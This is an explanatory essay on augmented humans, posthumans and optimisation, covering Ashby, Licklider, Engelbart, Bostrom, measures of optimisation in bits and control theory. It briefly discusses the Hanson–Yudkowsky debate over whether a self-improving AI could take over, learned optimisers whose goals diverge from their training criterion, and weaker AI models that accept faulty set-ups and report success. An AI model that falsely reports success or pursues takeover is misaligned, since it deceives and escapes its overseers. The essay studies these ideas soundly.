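# Augmented Humans and Posthumans as Optimisers: Who Does the Optimising in a Human–Computer System?

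## What do "augmented human", "posthuman" and "optimiser" mean?

Human augmentation is the practice of extending what a person can do by adding something to them, such as a tool, a drug, an implant or, perhaps one day, an edited gene. Intelligence amplification is the part that concerns thinking, and it covers anything that raises a person's power to solve problems. Philosophers and futurists also discuss posthumans, beings with abilities beyond the reach of any present human, and uploads, minds that would run as programs on a computer. Throughout the subject, when a person and a machine together reach a result that the person could not have reached alone, it is not obvious which of them found it, or in what sense the result still belongs to the person.

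A good first example is the search for battery materials described in *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The goal was to find a solid electrolyte, the layer that carries charged lithium atoms across a battery without using liquid. Software generated 32,598,079 candidate materials by substituting elements from a list of 54 into known crystal structures. Machine-learning models then estimated which candidates would be stable, which left 589,609. Further filters kept the materials that contained enough lithium, conducted electrons poorly and could withstand a battery's voltages, and slower physics simulations rechecked those that remained. A last round removed materials that were stiff or heavy or contained expensive elements, leaving 23. The whole search took less than eighty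 hours on about a thousand virtual machines.

The researchers then took over and chose four yttrium chlorides to make in the laboratory. Attempts at three of them produced a compound chemists already knew well, but the fourth had the predicted structure. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery*, the team then built a working prototype.

Programs searched the 32 million candidates and rejected all but about one in 1.4 million. No person looked through them all; at one second each, that would take a year without sleep. But only the people wanted a battery, and they chose the 54 elements, set the threshold for every filter and decided that beryllium cost too much. The crystal structures came from a database that other chemists had spent decades filling. The machine's share of such searches has since grown. *Screening 39 billion protostructures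 for materials discovery* (Parackal, 2026) describes a search more than a thousand times larger.

### Optimisation, with and without a mind

That search was an example of optimisation, a process that reliably moves some part of the world into a small set of outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. A preference ordering is a ranking from better to worse, and nobody needs to have it in mind.

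The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, explains the idea with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost every way of arranging those atoms gives no vehicle at all, and among the arrangements that do drive, a great many have a broken air conditioner. The Corolla is not the best car possible, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target to get one that good. (How to put a number on the feat is a technical matter with troubles of its own.)

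Some optimisation takes a mind, or at least something that does a mind's job. Planning is the usual example. A chess player looks ahead through possible lines of play, few of which win, and picks one that does. Yudkowsky points out that someone facing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could predict its victory far more easily than its moves. He treats it as a practical sign of optimisation in general when an outcome is easier to predict than the steps that lead to it.

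Natural selection works without a mind or an intention. Mutations arise by chance, but which of them last depends on which organisms survive and breed. Over a few billion years, this process can produce an animal such as a rabbit.

An optimiser is the system, or the part of a system, to which someone attributes an optimisation. Naming the optimiser is harder than recognising the optimisation, and theorists dispute whether anyone can always single out one part. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that the same car-builder would build a much worse car if he had been raised in the early 1900s, and might manage a wooden bicycle if he were stranded on a desert island. The commenter questioned how much of the modern car is his doing. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he wrote of "optimization processes" and avoided plain "optimizer". He said that a nuclear power plant takes an economy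 and a history of science as well as a crew.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts something as an optimiser only if it searches internally through options, such as plans or designs, for those that score well on an objective that it also represents internally. This definition doesn't depend on what the thing achieves, so a bottle cap isn't an optimiser even though it keeps water in a bottle. The person who searched through possible stoppers and chose the cap is an optimiser.

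Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an "optimizing system" rather than an optimiser. Such a physical system contains both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. It tends towards a small set of end states from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so after a disturbance. Flint imagines a team of builders sealed in with their materials, food and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. An observer can still distinguish the builders, who do the optimising, from the bricks. A tree also recovers after losing a branch and keeps growing towards its full size, but Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree optimises the rest. No formal definition of optimisation is generally accepted, and the research page *Defining optimization* lists finding one among its core problems.

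### The routes of augmentation

External tools are the oldest route to augmentation. *Intelligence Amplification*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, defines its subject as using information technology to strengthen human thinking rather than replace human judgment. It traces the idea to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby in 1956 and to Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory built an early hypertext system for office and research work. This definition assumes that the human does the thinking and the machine is a tool.

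Design software shows how much a tool can now do. NASA's *Generative Design* describes how a specialist at Goddard Space Flight Center starts from a mission's requirements and draws the surfaces where a part must connect to its neighbours. Commercial AI software then generates the part. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) compares designs for one bracket. Two human experts spent two days on their designs, while the software finished its own in about an hour. The software's brackets were stiffer, stronger and easier to make.

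AI assistants take a task in ordinary language and work out what to try next. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a stent, a small metal mesh tube that doctors expand inside an artery. The model could alter about 1,650 values in the design and run fifteen simulations of roughly two hours each. It read the full results, wrote its own code to analyse them, and lowered the target quantity, a high percentile of the strains in the stent's bends, by 32%. Using the model cost 19 dollars. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser limited to the same number of simulations, achieved a reduction of a tenth and then stopped improving. Nobody intervened during the model's run, but people had written the simulation set-up, the objective and the limits on the design. Starostina and colleagues still leave the set-up to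 a person because weaker models accept faulty set-ups and report success.

A brain–computer interface is a device that records or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer. In 2026, implanted ones exist as medical devices for a small number of patients. China's regulator approved the first invasive system for clinical use in March, according to Chu's *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*. The device reads brain signals and drives an air-powered glove so that people with spinal injuries in the neck can grasp things, according to a Chinese trade report, 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). Doctors had written twelve commercial prescriptions for it by mid-November. In the United States, Neuralink has permission to start a pivotal trial, the late stage that regulators rely on, after work with some thirty participants. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward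 Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the implant remains investigational. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that implants are starting to move from short laboratory sessions into long-term and home use, though study groups are still small. These devices restore abilities lost to injury or illness, but do not yet take anyone beyond the ordinary human range.

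Drugs and gene editing have so far done less for healthy minds. Many people drink coffee to stay alert, and some take prescription stimulants to study, with modest gains at best. Doctors now use gene editing to treat inherited diseases such as sickle-cell disease, but no approved gene therapy makes a healthy person more intelligent. Intelligence depends on a very large number of genetic variants with tiny effects, so it is unclear what anyone would edit.

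Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind as a program, called an upload or an emulation. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and nobody knows for certain how much detail would be enough. Philosophers keep returning to uploading because it is the limiting case of augmentation, in which all of the person's thinking would happen on the machine and no separate human part would be left to credit.

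### What makes someone posthuman

Writers have used "posthuman" in very different senses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, suspects that the word causes more confusion than clarity, and so pins it down before using it. A posthuman, for him, is a being with at least one posthuman capacity. A posthuman capacity is a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the most that any current human could attain without new technology. He counts three general central capacities, without claiming that the list is complete:

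- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as an ear for music or a sense of humour
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people

A being needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman. Someone with an unremarkable mind who stayed vigorous for five hundred years would qualify. Jeanne Calment, who died at 122, does not, because, as Bostrom explains in a footnote, she did not stay fully active and productive throughout her life.

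Bostrom's definition depends on what a being can do and experience, not on its species. This fits his question, which is whether it could be good for people now alive to become posthuman. Ancestry and genes would be a poor guide to that, because a person with a heavily edited genome might lead an ordinary life, while someone who kept all the genes she was born with might have thoughts that nobody today could follow. He adds that a posthuman might well remain a human being, depending on how broadly one takes the word "human".

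The definition also separates the posthuman from the merely augmented. Bostrom describes a gradual transformation in which you first concentrate better, remember names, watch less television and take up the saxophone. These early changes stay within the range of what some humans already do. Much later, you celebrate your 170th birthday in a language that no unaugmented person could follow. Only this later stage is posthuman, and nobody in 2026 is near it.

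The battery researchers are harder to classify. Using a thousand virtual machines, they did something no unaided human could do. But the ability was narrow, and Bostrom requires a general one. Whether the ability belonged to the researchers or to the data centre depends on whether a tool can be part of the person who uses it.

### Three questions in one

Asking who found the battery material combines three questions: which part of the system does the selecting, whose goals the result serves, and whether the subject who began is the same one who ends up acting. With augmentation, these questions can have different answers, whereas in ordinary life one answer usually fits all three. For example, a woman who works out a chess move in her head selects the move, wants the win, and is the same person who then moves the piece.

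In the stent example, GPT-6 Astra chose what to change and which designs to test, so the machine did most of the selecting, but the engineers set the aim of lowering the strain. By writing a different objective, they could have used the same model to design a different kind of stent. Changing what a system aims at while leaving its ability to reach its aims intact is called retargeting. *The ground of optimization* gives a simpler example, a robot that moves a vase to a certain spot. Changing a few entries in its memory would make it carry the vase somewhere else just as competently.

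A selection process can also produce something whose goals differ from the criterion used to select it. Hubinger and colleagues give humans as an example. Roughly speaking, natural selection favoured brains that helped to spread their owners' genes. But people use their brains to plan for what they themselves care about, and some decide not to have children.

The third question can also have a separate answer. Suppose the head of a materials laboratory retires and her successor continues the search with the same programs, filters and aims. The goals are the same, but the subject has changed. The goals can also change while the subject stays the same, as when someone wants quite different things after a religious conversion but her friends have no doubt about who she is.

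Deeper changes are harder to judge. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, whose body and mind gradually change into those of the composer Joseph Haydn. Bloggs agrees, by his own standards, that Haydn's life is better. By the end, the man writing symphonies has none of Bloggs's memories, goals or personality. Whether Bloggs has become a great composer or has ceased to exist depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers disagree about that.

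## How can a person get out more intelligence than they put in?

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) asked whether machines could multiply thinking as they multiply physical power. A factory worker can call on a thousand horsepower, though his own muscles supply only about a tenth of one. Amplifying an ordinary IQ by the same ratio would raise it to a million, whereas the tests of Ashby's day had found nobody above 200. He remarked that the Romans probably thought about breeding stronger slaves, but that the great gains in physical power came only when people turned from their own muscles to sources in nature, as James Watt did with steam. Ashby wanted to find a comparable source of intelligence outside the head.

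### Generating is easy, choosing is hard

Ashby set aside the question of what intelligence really is and asked where answers to problems can be found. He decided that they are everywhere. A child who scribbles symbols at random may write cos²x + sin²x = 1, a true equation of trigonometry. It has thirteen symbols, and if each could be any of fifty signs, there are 50<sup>13</sup> possible strings, or about 2<sup>73</sup>. About 73 yes-or-no choices are therefore enough to specify the equation. Collisions between air molecules can also supply such choices, since each molecule turns left or right. Ashby calculated that, with a suitable code, the molecules in every cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second.

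The random motion of air, read as a code, shows no mathematical ability, because it produces cos²x + sin²x = 2 as often as cos²x + sin²x = 1. A child who learns some mathematics stops writing the false versions, and so produces less than before. Ashby concluded that people are wrong to admire geniuses for producing new ideas. A kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can produce plenty of them, but the ability to reject the bad ones is rare. On this view, solving a problem means selecting appropriately from a set of possibilities. An intelligence amplifier could therefore take its possibilities from any random source, as long as it had something that selected well.

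### How a small selection can start a large one

Ashby used an analogy with power to answer the objection that a selecting device can do no more than its designer, since it can select only what he made it to select. Medieval engineers, he said, must have reasoned the same way about machines. They knew levers and pulleys, and knew that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet one stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics. His muscles lift the coal into the furnace, and then the burning coal drives the wheels. Energy is conserved in both stages, but the second involves far more of it than the first.

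Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener picks a sieve, which then removes the stones from the soil. The directors of a large firm appoint a personnel manager, who chooses the staff.

Ashby illustrates this with a telephone example. He needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green, so deciding to ring Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 others in the directory, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). They have both selected the same number, but she selected it from a much larger set. Ashby counts this as amplification because his one bit directly determined her 15.6.

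### A machine that settles on the answer

A secretary already knows how to use a directory, but Ashby also needed a way for a machine to select an answer that nobody could have told it to look for. He found one in the behaviour of coupled systems. Suppose two systems continually affect each other. A resting state is one in which a system would stay for good. The pair can come to rest only if each system is at rest under the conditions the other provides, so each has what Ashby called a power of veto over the other's resting states.

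A designer can use that veto by connecting the thing that needs changing, such as an economy, to a selector that comes to rest only when it receives a signal that some wanted condition holds. As long as the condition fails, the selector keeps disturbing the economy, which moves from state to state. If the whole system ever settles, the condition must hold. The selector needs a way to detect the condition and a supply of fresh disturbances, but no theory of how to bring the condition about. Ashby proved this as a small theorem, which guarantees that a permanent resting state is a solution, but not that the system will reach one soon.

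Ashby had already built a machine on this principle, the homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of components that acted on one another through complex feedback, and four needles showed their state. The goal was for all four needles to be stable at the centre. A bystander could set the connections however he pleased. If the needles then strayed, the selector kept changing the settings inside the boxes until the needles were stable at the centre again. It drew on about 300,000 combinations, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers without foreseeing which would work. Finding a working combination was a selection of about 18 bits if only one would work, or about ten bits if three hundred would.

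Blind trial can take far too long, a problem Ashby spent half his paper on. Suppose a problem has a thousand components, each of which could have any of a hundred values. Testing every combination at one per second would take about 10<sup>1993</sup> years, and a machine that tested a million million per second would still need 10<sup>1981</sup> years. But if the selector can settle each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day at one per second. The search becomes practical only when the problem has some structure to exploit, which past experience often reveals. Ashby had reasons to hope that social and economic problems would break up into parts like this, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

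### What Ashby's reply leaves open

Ashby shows that a selector can make a larger selection than the person who set it going, but even a very large selection can involve no discretion. Measured in bits, the secretary did nearly all the selecting of the plumber. Most people would still say that Ashby chose Green and she looked him up, because once she had heard the name, only one entry would do.

The size of the human share also depends on the set of options it is measured against. Ashby's decision is worth one bit because he had only two plumbers in mind. Measured against everybody in the directory, the name "Green" had already narrowed the field to one before the secretary opened the book. Later measures of optimisation in bits have the same problem. Ashby concedes something similar when he imagines setting his machine to work on a whole society. The user asks for fewer than 100,000 unemployed,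 fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Ashby writes that the size of this selection depends on the conditions "we might have named but did not".

Those unnamed conditions also matter because a machine that stops when the three figures are right will stop even if the society is hateful in some way that nobody thought to list. The user supplies the goals, but the machine works only towards those the user managed to write down.

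In a dictionary entry on intelligence amplification for *Principia Cybernetica Web*, the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff writes that human intelligence enters through the choice of criterion and the construction of the machine, but the designer need not know the full range of alternatives. If a programmer lists all the good chess moves, the computer can play no better than the programmer. But if it works out more moves than the programmer could and remembers which ones failed, it can outplay the programmer. Some of the credit then seems to belong to neither of them. An editor's introduction to the reprint of Ashby's paper argues that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment, since the environment supplied the information from which the machine learned.

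### Keeping the person in the loop

Ashby's designer has nothing left to do once he has built and connected the selector. Other researchers wanted the person to stay coupled to the machine while the problem was being solved, but they disagreed about what the person would do.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) reports that he could find no study of how technical people spend their thinking time, so he tried to keep track of his own in the spring and summer of 1957. He soon noticed that he was mainly keeping records, and had to scale the project down. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make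 the results comparable, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to notice that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it would take.

Licklider knew that this was a sample of one, and he hoped that he was not typical. But his figures imply a limit on how much a purely clerical machine could have sped up his work. If it had done the whole 85 per cent instantly, the other 15 per cent would have remained, and he would have worked a little under seven times as fast. The larger gain may have come from working on problems that he had been avoiding.

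Licklider's remedy was a partnership, which he compared to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. Licklider distinguished this partnership from a tool, which only extends a person's arm or eye, and from the automated control systems of his day, in which the remaining people did whatever the engineers had failed to automate.

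He didn't think this division of labour would be permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that by 1980 machines would be able to do militarily significant thinking on their own. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He also didn't expect that an observer could always tell the partners' contributions apart. If the man and the computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests what the man's intuition already favoured, it is hard to say who made the decision.

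Licklider's user attends to the computer all the time, whereas Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, wanted a machine that its user could forget. They proposed altering astronauts to suit space, because they thought carrying a bubble of Earth's air was no better than a fish bringing water onto land. They coined the word "cyborg" for a person with added parts that extend the body's self-regulation without conscious effort. An astronaut who must keep checking dials to stay alive, they wrote, "becomes a slave to the machine". The cyborg's devices would keep him alive without his attention, leaving him free to explore, create, think and feel.

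A small osmotic pump that could sit under the skin already existed. It could release as little as a hundredth of a millilitre of a drug each day for 200 days, and researchers had implanted such pumps in rats. Clynes and Kline suggested connecting one to a sensor. The device would measure the astronaut's blood pressure, compare it with a reference value, and use the difference to control the release of a drug that raised or lowered the pressure. Like Ashby's homeostat, it would act until a variable was back where it should be, but it would apply a known remedy instead of searching for one at random.

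This design amplifies intelligence only indirectly, by freeing attention. It also clearly separates selecting the dose from setting the goal. The device picks the dose without the astronaut noticing, but somebody has to know what blood pressure is best in space and set the reference value. Changing that value would change the blood pressure the loop maintains. In one case, Clynes and Kline took the decision away from the astronaut entirely. They wanted a crewmate or someone on Earth to be able to trigger the drug remotely, because a person in a psychotic episode often denies that anything is wrong and may refuse treatment.

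In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out four means by which a culture extends people's basic abilities: artefacts, language, methods of work and training. He treated the person and these means as one system, which he named H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. It follows that no one is unaugmented to begin with. Someone writing a memo with a pencil already depends on an alphabet, the idea of a memo and years of school.

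To see how much a tool affects thinking, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slow and imprecise, he had to write larger to go faster, and his arm tired. He argued that if people had never had a better writing tool, they would have kept different records, organised commerce and government differently, and written out fewer long calculations and arguments. He also imagined a better tool, a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts with the sweep of a stylus. A writer using it would put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, then adopt more complicated ways of working that had never been worth the trouble.

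Engelbart also asked where the intelligence in such a system is. A computer doing something sophisticated can be broken down successively into program statements, machine instructions, circuits and transistors, and no component at any level is intelligent. He concluded that the intelligence lies in the organisation, and thought the same was true of nerve cells in a brain. When colleagues joked that he was after an "intelligence amplifier", Ashby's term, he first rejected it. He later accepted it on the condition that amplification did not mean raising anyone's native intelligence. In his view, the whole H-LAM/T system possesses the amplified intelligence.

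That clearly answers who does the selecting, though Engelbart gets there partly by counting everything involved as part of the system. He didn't extend the answer to goals. In his account, the system exists to develop the human's comprehension and pursue the human's goals, and he expected the key decision on a hard problem to come from the human's mind. He was more flexible about who controls the work. In a fictional demonstration in the 1962 report, a researcher asks the computer to help him name and define a new concept. The computer asks him a series of questions and works out the definition from his answers, and he remarks that it is now "in the executive seat".

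### Tools for making better tools

If better tools make people better at hard problems, and making tools is a hard problem, each gain might make the next one easier. Engelbart based his research plan on this "basic regenerative feature". He recommended going for the quickest gains first and using them to pursue the next ones. He would augment computer programmers first, partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, and partly because his own researchers had to write programs. Four to six people would develop aids for the kind of programming their research required. He expected any progress to be obvious without careful measurement, and if none was obvious after a year or so, it would be time for more science. A later group would keep improving its own tools, lifting itself "by the bootstraps", while another turned the results into systems for the outside world.

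Engelbart's team built much of what he had described, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about why the feedback loop had not run away, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

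Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools that are good for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He said Engelbart had come closest to trying this of anyone he knew of, though Engelbart never talked of taking over the world. Engelbart had understood the century's most powerful invention earlier than almost anyone, and had a skilled team and many years. Even so, the tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, not even at improving tools.

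Hanson didn't think Engelbart lacked some key idea, and doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped him much. Tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use them, and no small team can supply these alone. Hanson added that knowledge leaks, and that a leader finds it hard to keep the gains when rivals can copy one another and share standards, or when firms depend on one another for parts. He thought this was mainly why farming and industry had spread their benefits more widely than some earlier breakthroughs in the history of life. He asked why, if nobody would bet on UberTool, anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single one, to improve itself and take over.

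Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the human brain. A word processor helps with typing and rearranging text, but good sentences and arguments come from processes in the brain that nobody can inspect and that no software of the time could improve. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing comes from struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have gone differently if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

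He expressed the general point with a number, k, borrowed from the physics of chain reactions, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Here it is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement brings. His example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. Say that it makes itself 20 per cent faster and can therefore find a fifth as much improvement again on the next pass. The total gain goes from 20 per cent to 24, then 24.8, and never passes 25:

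20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25

If k is 0.2, the process dies out. The gains continue without limit only if k is at least 1, and Yudkowsky thought it was well below 1 for computer tools.

Yudkowsky had suggested that a computer might give its user a 10 per cent advantage. Hanson questioned whether an office worker was only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even when the work was to create better computer tools. He also saw no reason to call only changes to "mental architecture" recursive, since many other innovations widen the range of things that people can deliberately improve. Yudkowsky answered that the relevant part of the gain is the part that goes into making still better tools, and that office work contributes little of that. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

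Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had measured that part. Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrations, and he admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart. The outcome supports Hanson's account but also fits Yudkowsky's, and Yudkowsky accepted much of what Hanson said. He calculated that if a team makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work yields half a per cent overall. One reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog that carried the posts, noted that Engelbart expected people to learn a one-handed keyboard on which they pressed several keys at once, and suspected that the team's weak point was business sense. Another reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's reply, argued that the loop had worked across the whole industry, since nobody could lay out the next processor without computers that run on the current one.

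Yudkowsky's account also has to explain EURISKO, a 1980s program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It used rules of thumb to design things such as fleets for a war game, and it could apply its rules to the rules themselves, including those for making new rules. EURISKO thus came closer to rewriting its own thinking than Engelbart's team could. Yet its progress stalled, even with Lenat pruning its rules. Yudkowsky himself concluded that access to your own workings is not enough if you lack the insight to improve them.

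The two accounts differ on what happens when the tool does the inventing. Yudkowsky said that it would be "a different story" if UberTool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual labour that the outside world had been supplying. Hanson's account implies that even a very capable small group would still need the many small discoveries made elsewhere. Some AI systems carry out AI research in 2026, so this disagreement can be tested with them, as it could not be with Engelbart's mouse.

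## How can optimisation be divided between a person and a machine?

When Ashby had his secretary ring Green, he counted one bit for himself and 15.6 for her. Those figures record how far each of them narrowed a set of options, but not whether anyone was better off. Yudkowsky's measure brings in what somebody wanted. In his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, he ranks the possible outcomes by a preference ordering, counts those at least as good as the one achieved, and divides by the number of all outcomes. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share is the amount of optimisation in bits:

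bits = −log<sub>2</sub> (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, getting the second-best of eight outcomes scores two bits, because two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good. Getting the best outcome would score three bits.

Suppose an engineer is designing a bracket with twenty undecided features, each with two options, so there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible designs. A program goes through them all and shortlists eight, and the engineer picks one. The program has cut 2<sup>20</sup> designs to 2<sup>3</sup>, a selection of 17 bits, and her choice adds three bits.

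The value of those 20 bits to her depends on how the program drew up the list. If she gave it her own ordering of the designs and it returned the top eight, she can take the best bracket of all, which scores 20 bits on her ordering. If the program ranked the designs by something unrelated to her preferences, the shortlist might as well be random. The best of eight random designs typically has about a ninth of the field level with it or above it, so it scores a little over three bits. The program narrowed the field just as much, but almost all of that narrowing was useless to her. If the program ranked the designs exactly backwards, it would offer her the eight she liked least, and the best of those would score about a hundred-thousandth of a bit.

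Now suppose the company behind the program cares about stiffness and has it list the eight stiffest brackets. The engineer chooses by appearance, which is unrelated to stiffness. Whichever bracket she picks scores at least 17 bits on the company's ranking but only about three on hers, so the number of bits depends on whose preferences we use to rank the brackets.

Yudkowsky's measure has the advantage over counting how far the options have narrowed that features the engineer doesn't care about don't raise the score. Suppose she leaves ten more such features open, such as the colour of the paint. The program now cuts 2<sup>30</sup> designs to eight, so its selection grows from 17 bits to 27. The result still scores 20 on her ordering, because each design now has 1,024 versions that she likes equally well.

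### What the count leaves out

When some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, the share in Yudkowsky's formula becomes the probability of doing at least this well with no optimiser at work. That probability can be hard to estimate. If a room had one chance in 2,048 of being tidy without a cleaning robot, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. If there was already an even chance that a human cleaner would come and tidy it, the robot scores one bit for the same work. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thinks that finding the right default is basically the entire problem. Another worried that a program would stop counting as an optimiser for the person who wrote it, since she knows where it will end up. The reply was that the comparison is with a world in which the program isn't running, and her knowledge of the program doesn't change that.

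A bare ordering also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The engineer's choice is worth three bits whether the eight brackets are nearly identical or seven of them will snap. The review considers several ways to include the strength of a preference and finds none satisfactory. One measures each outcome's value upwards from the worst possible outcome, but adding a catastrophe that had no chance of happening can then push the scores towards zero.

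The count also doesn't reflect effort. A commenter on the review imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but the first scores far higher. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared two tasks in which a computer must output ten million binary digits. In one task the digits must all be the same, and in the other they must form a music file that sounds nice. The first target is far smaller, since only two strings qualify, but a few lines of code will hit it. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the short program at once, and that the target would be very hard to hit by blind trial.

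This affects how people assign credit. *Measuring Optimization Power* returns to Deep Blue, which its programmers had to build only once but which has to search afresh in every game. Yudkowsky thinks that when people can see an obvious program for solving many problems, they give all the solutions together no more credit than they give for writing the program. They would therefore credit the programmers with every win, although each game takes as much selecting as it ever did. Another reader asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Someone answered that wealth is a way to outsource intelligence, as when you buy an iPhone instead of designing one. The buyer, much like the engineer, then chooses from a few finished designs after other people have rejected nearly all the alternatives.

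### How much can a few bits do?

The engineer contributed three of the 20 bits of selection. Other people do even less, perhaps only approving or refusing a single proposal. A theorem from control theory seems to strictly limit what such a person can achieve.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare controllers that act blindly, like a hand brake, with controllers that observe a system before choosing what to do to it. Their aim is to reduce the system's entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain its state is. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a state that could equally well be any of eight has three. They prove that

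entropy removed ≤ the most that blind control can remove + information gathered

Each bit that a controller gathers can therefore lower the entropy by at most one bit beyond what blind control achieves.

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't sense the switch's position can't reduce the uncertainty about it, because a random switch is just as random after a flip. A controller that senses the position first can flip the switch only when it is at 1, so the switch always ends up at 0. This controller gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 11 per cent of the time, both amounts fall to half a bit.

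Once a controller has taken its reading, the proof treats it as a blind controller facing the uncertainty that remains. From then on, it can remove no more uncertainty than a blind controller can. Any further reduction comes from the reading, which can't reduce uncertainty by more than the information it contains.

Removing entropy doesn't necessarily do anyone any good. A controller that always leaves the switch at 0 removes one bit even if everybody needed it at 1. Yudkowsky's essay connects removing entropy with doing good through the example of a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing that switch to the right setting moves a bit of entropy somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. On his view, optimisation moves disorder from things that somebody cares about to things that nobody cares about.

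Suppose someone is steering a boat through gusty wind, and all her corrections pass through a narrow link, such as the slow output of a brain implant. The theorem implies that her observations can't remove more uncertainty than the link can carry. Any further steadiness must come from the machine's own sensors or from the boat itself, whose keel rights it without using information.

The theorem can also show that someone has observed the system. Suppose a computer picks a secret string of five binary digits. If a player enters the same string, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the secret. A player who sees none of the digits can lower the entropy by at most one bit. If a team lowers it by 2.17 bits, the team must have received at least 1.17 bits of information about the secret. The true amount may be much larger, since a player who sees four of the five digits can get the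 same result. The theorem doesn't show which member of the team observed the secret.

The AI researcher John Wentworth conjectured that a similar limit applies to optimisation in general, so that observing N more bits lets a system do at most N more bits of optimising. He then found a counterexample, a channel that carries a million-bit message only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. With the wrong password, the output is zero. A sender who knows the password gets all million bits through, while one who has to guess it succeeds about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average.

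This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Touchette and Lloyd count how much more certain the final state has become, whereas Wentworth counted how much an onlooker could learn about the sender's goal from the outcome. Without the password, the output is almost certainly zero whatever the sender wants, but with it, the sender can make the output any message of a million bits. The theorem doesn't limit how much the password can widen the sender's choice of outcomes.

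The theorem holds even in a version where the password does remove uncertainty. Suppose the output starts as a million random bits and a wrong password leaves them unchanged. A sender who knows the password can replace them with a chosen message, removing a million bits of entropy using 50 bits of knowledge. The inequality still holds because Touchette and Lloyd define the blind term as the most entropy that blind control could remove from any starting distribution. In one such distribution, the password happens to match what the sender enters, so a blind sender also removes a million bits and the inequality rules out almost nothing.

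A person who contributes few bits can therefore matter very little or enormously. She will account for only a small part of the result if the job is to counteract many independent disturbances. But if a machine can do nearly everything and needs only a key, an approval or a choice between two aims from her, her few bits can decide the whole outcome.

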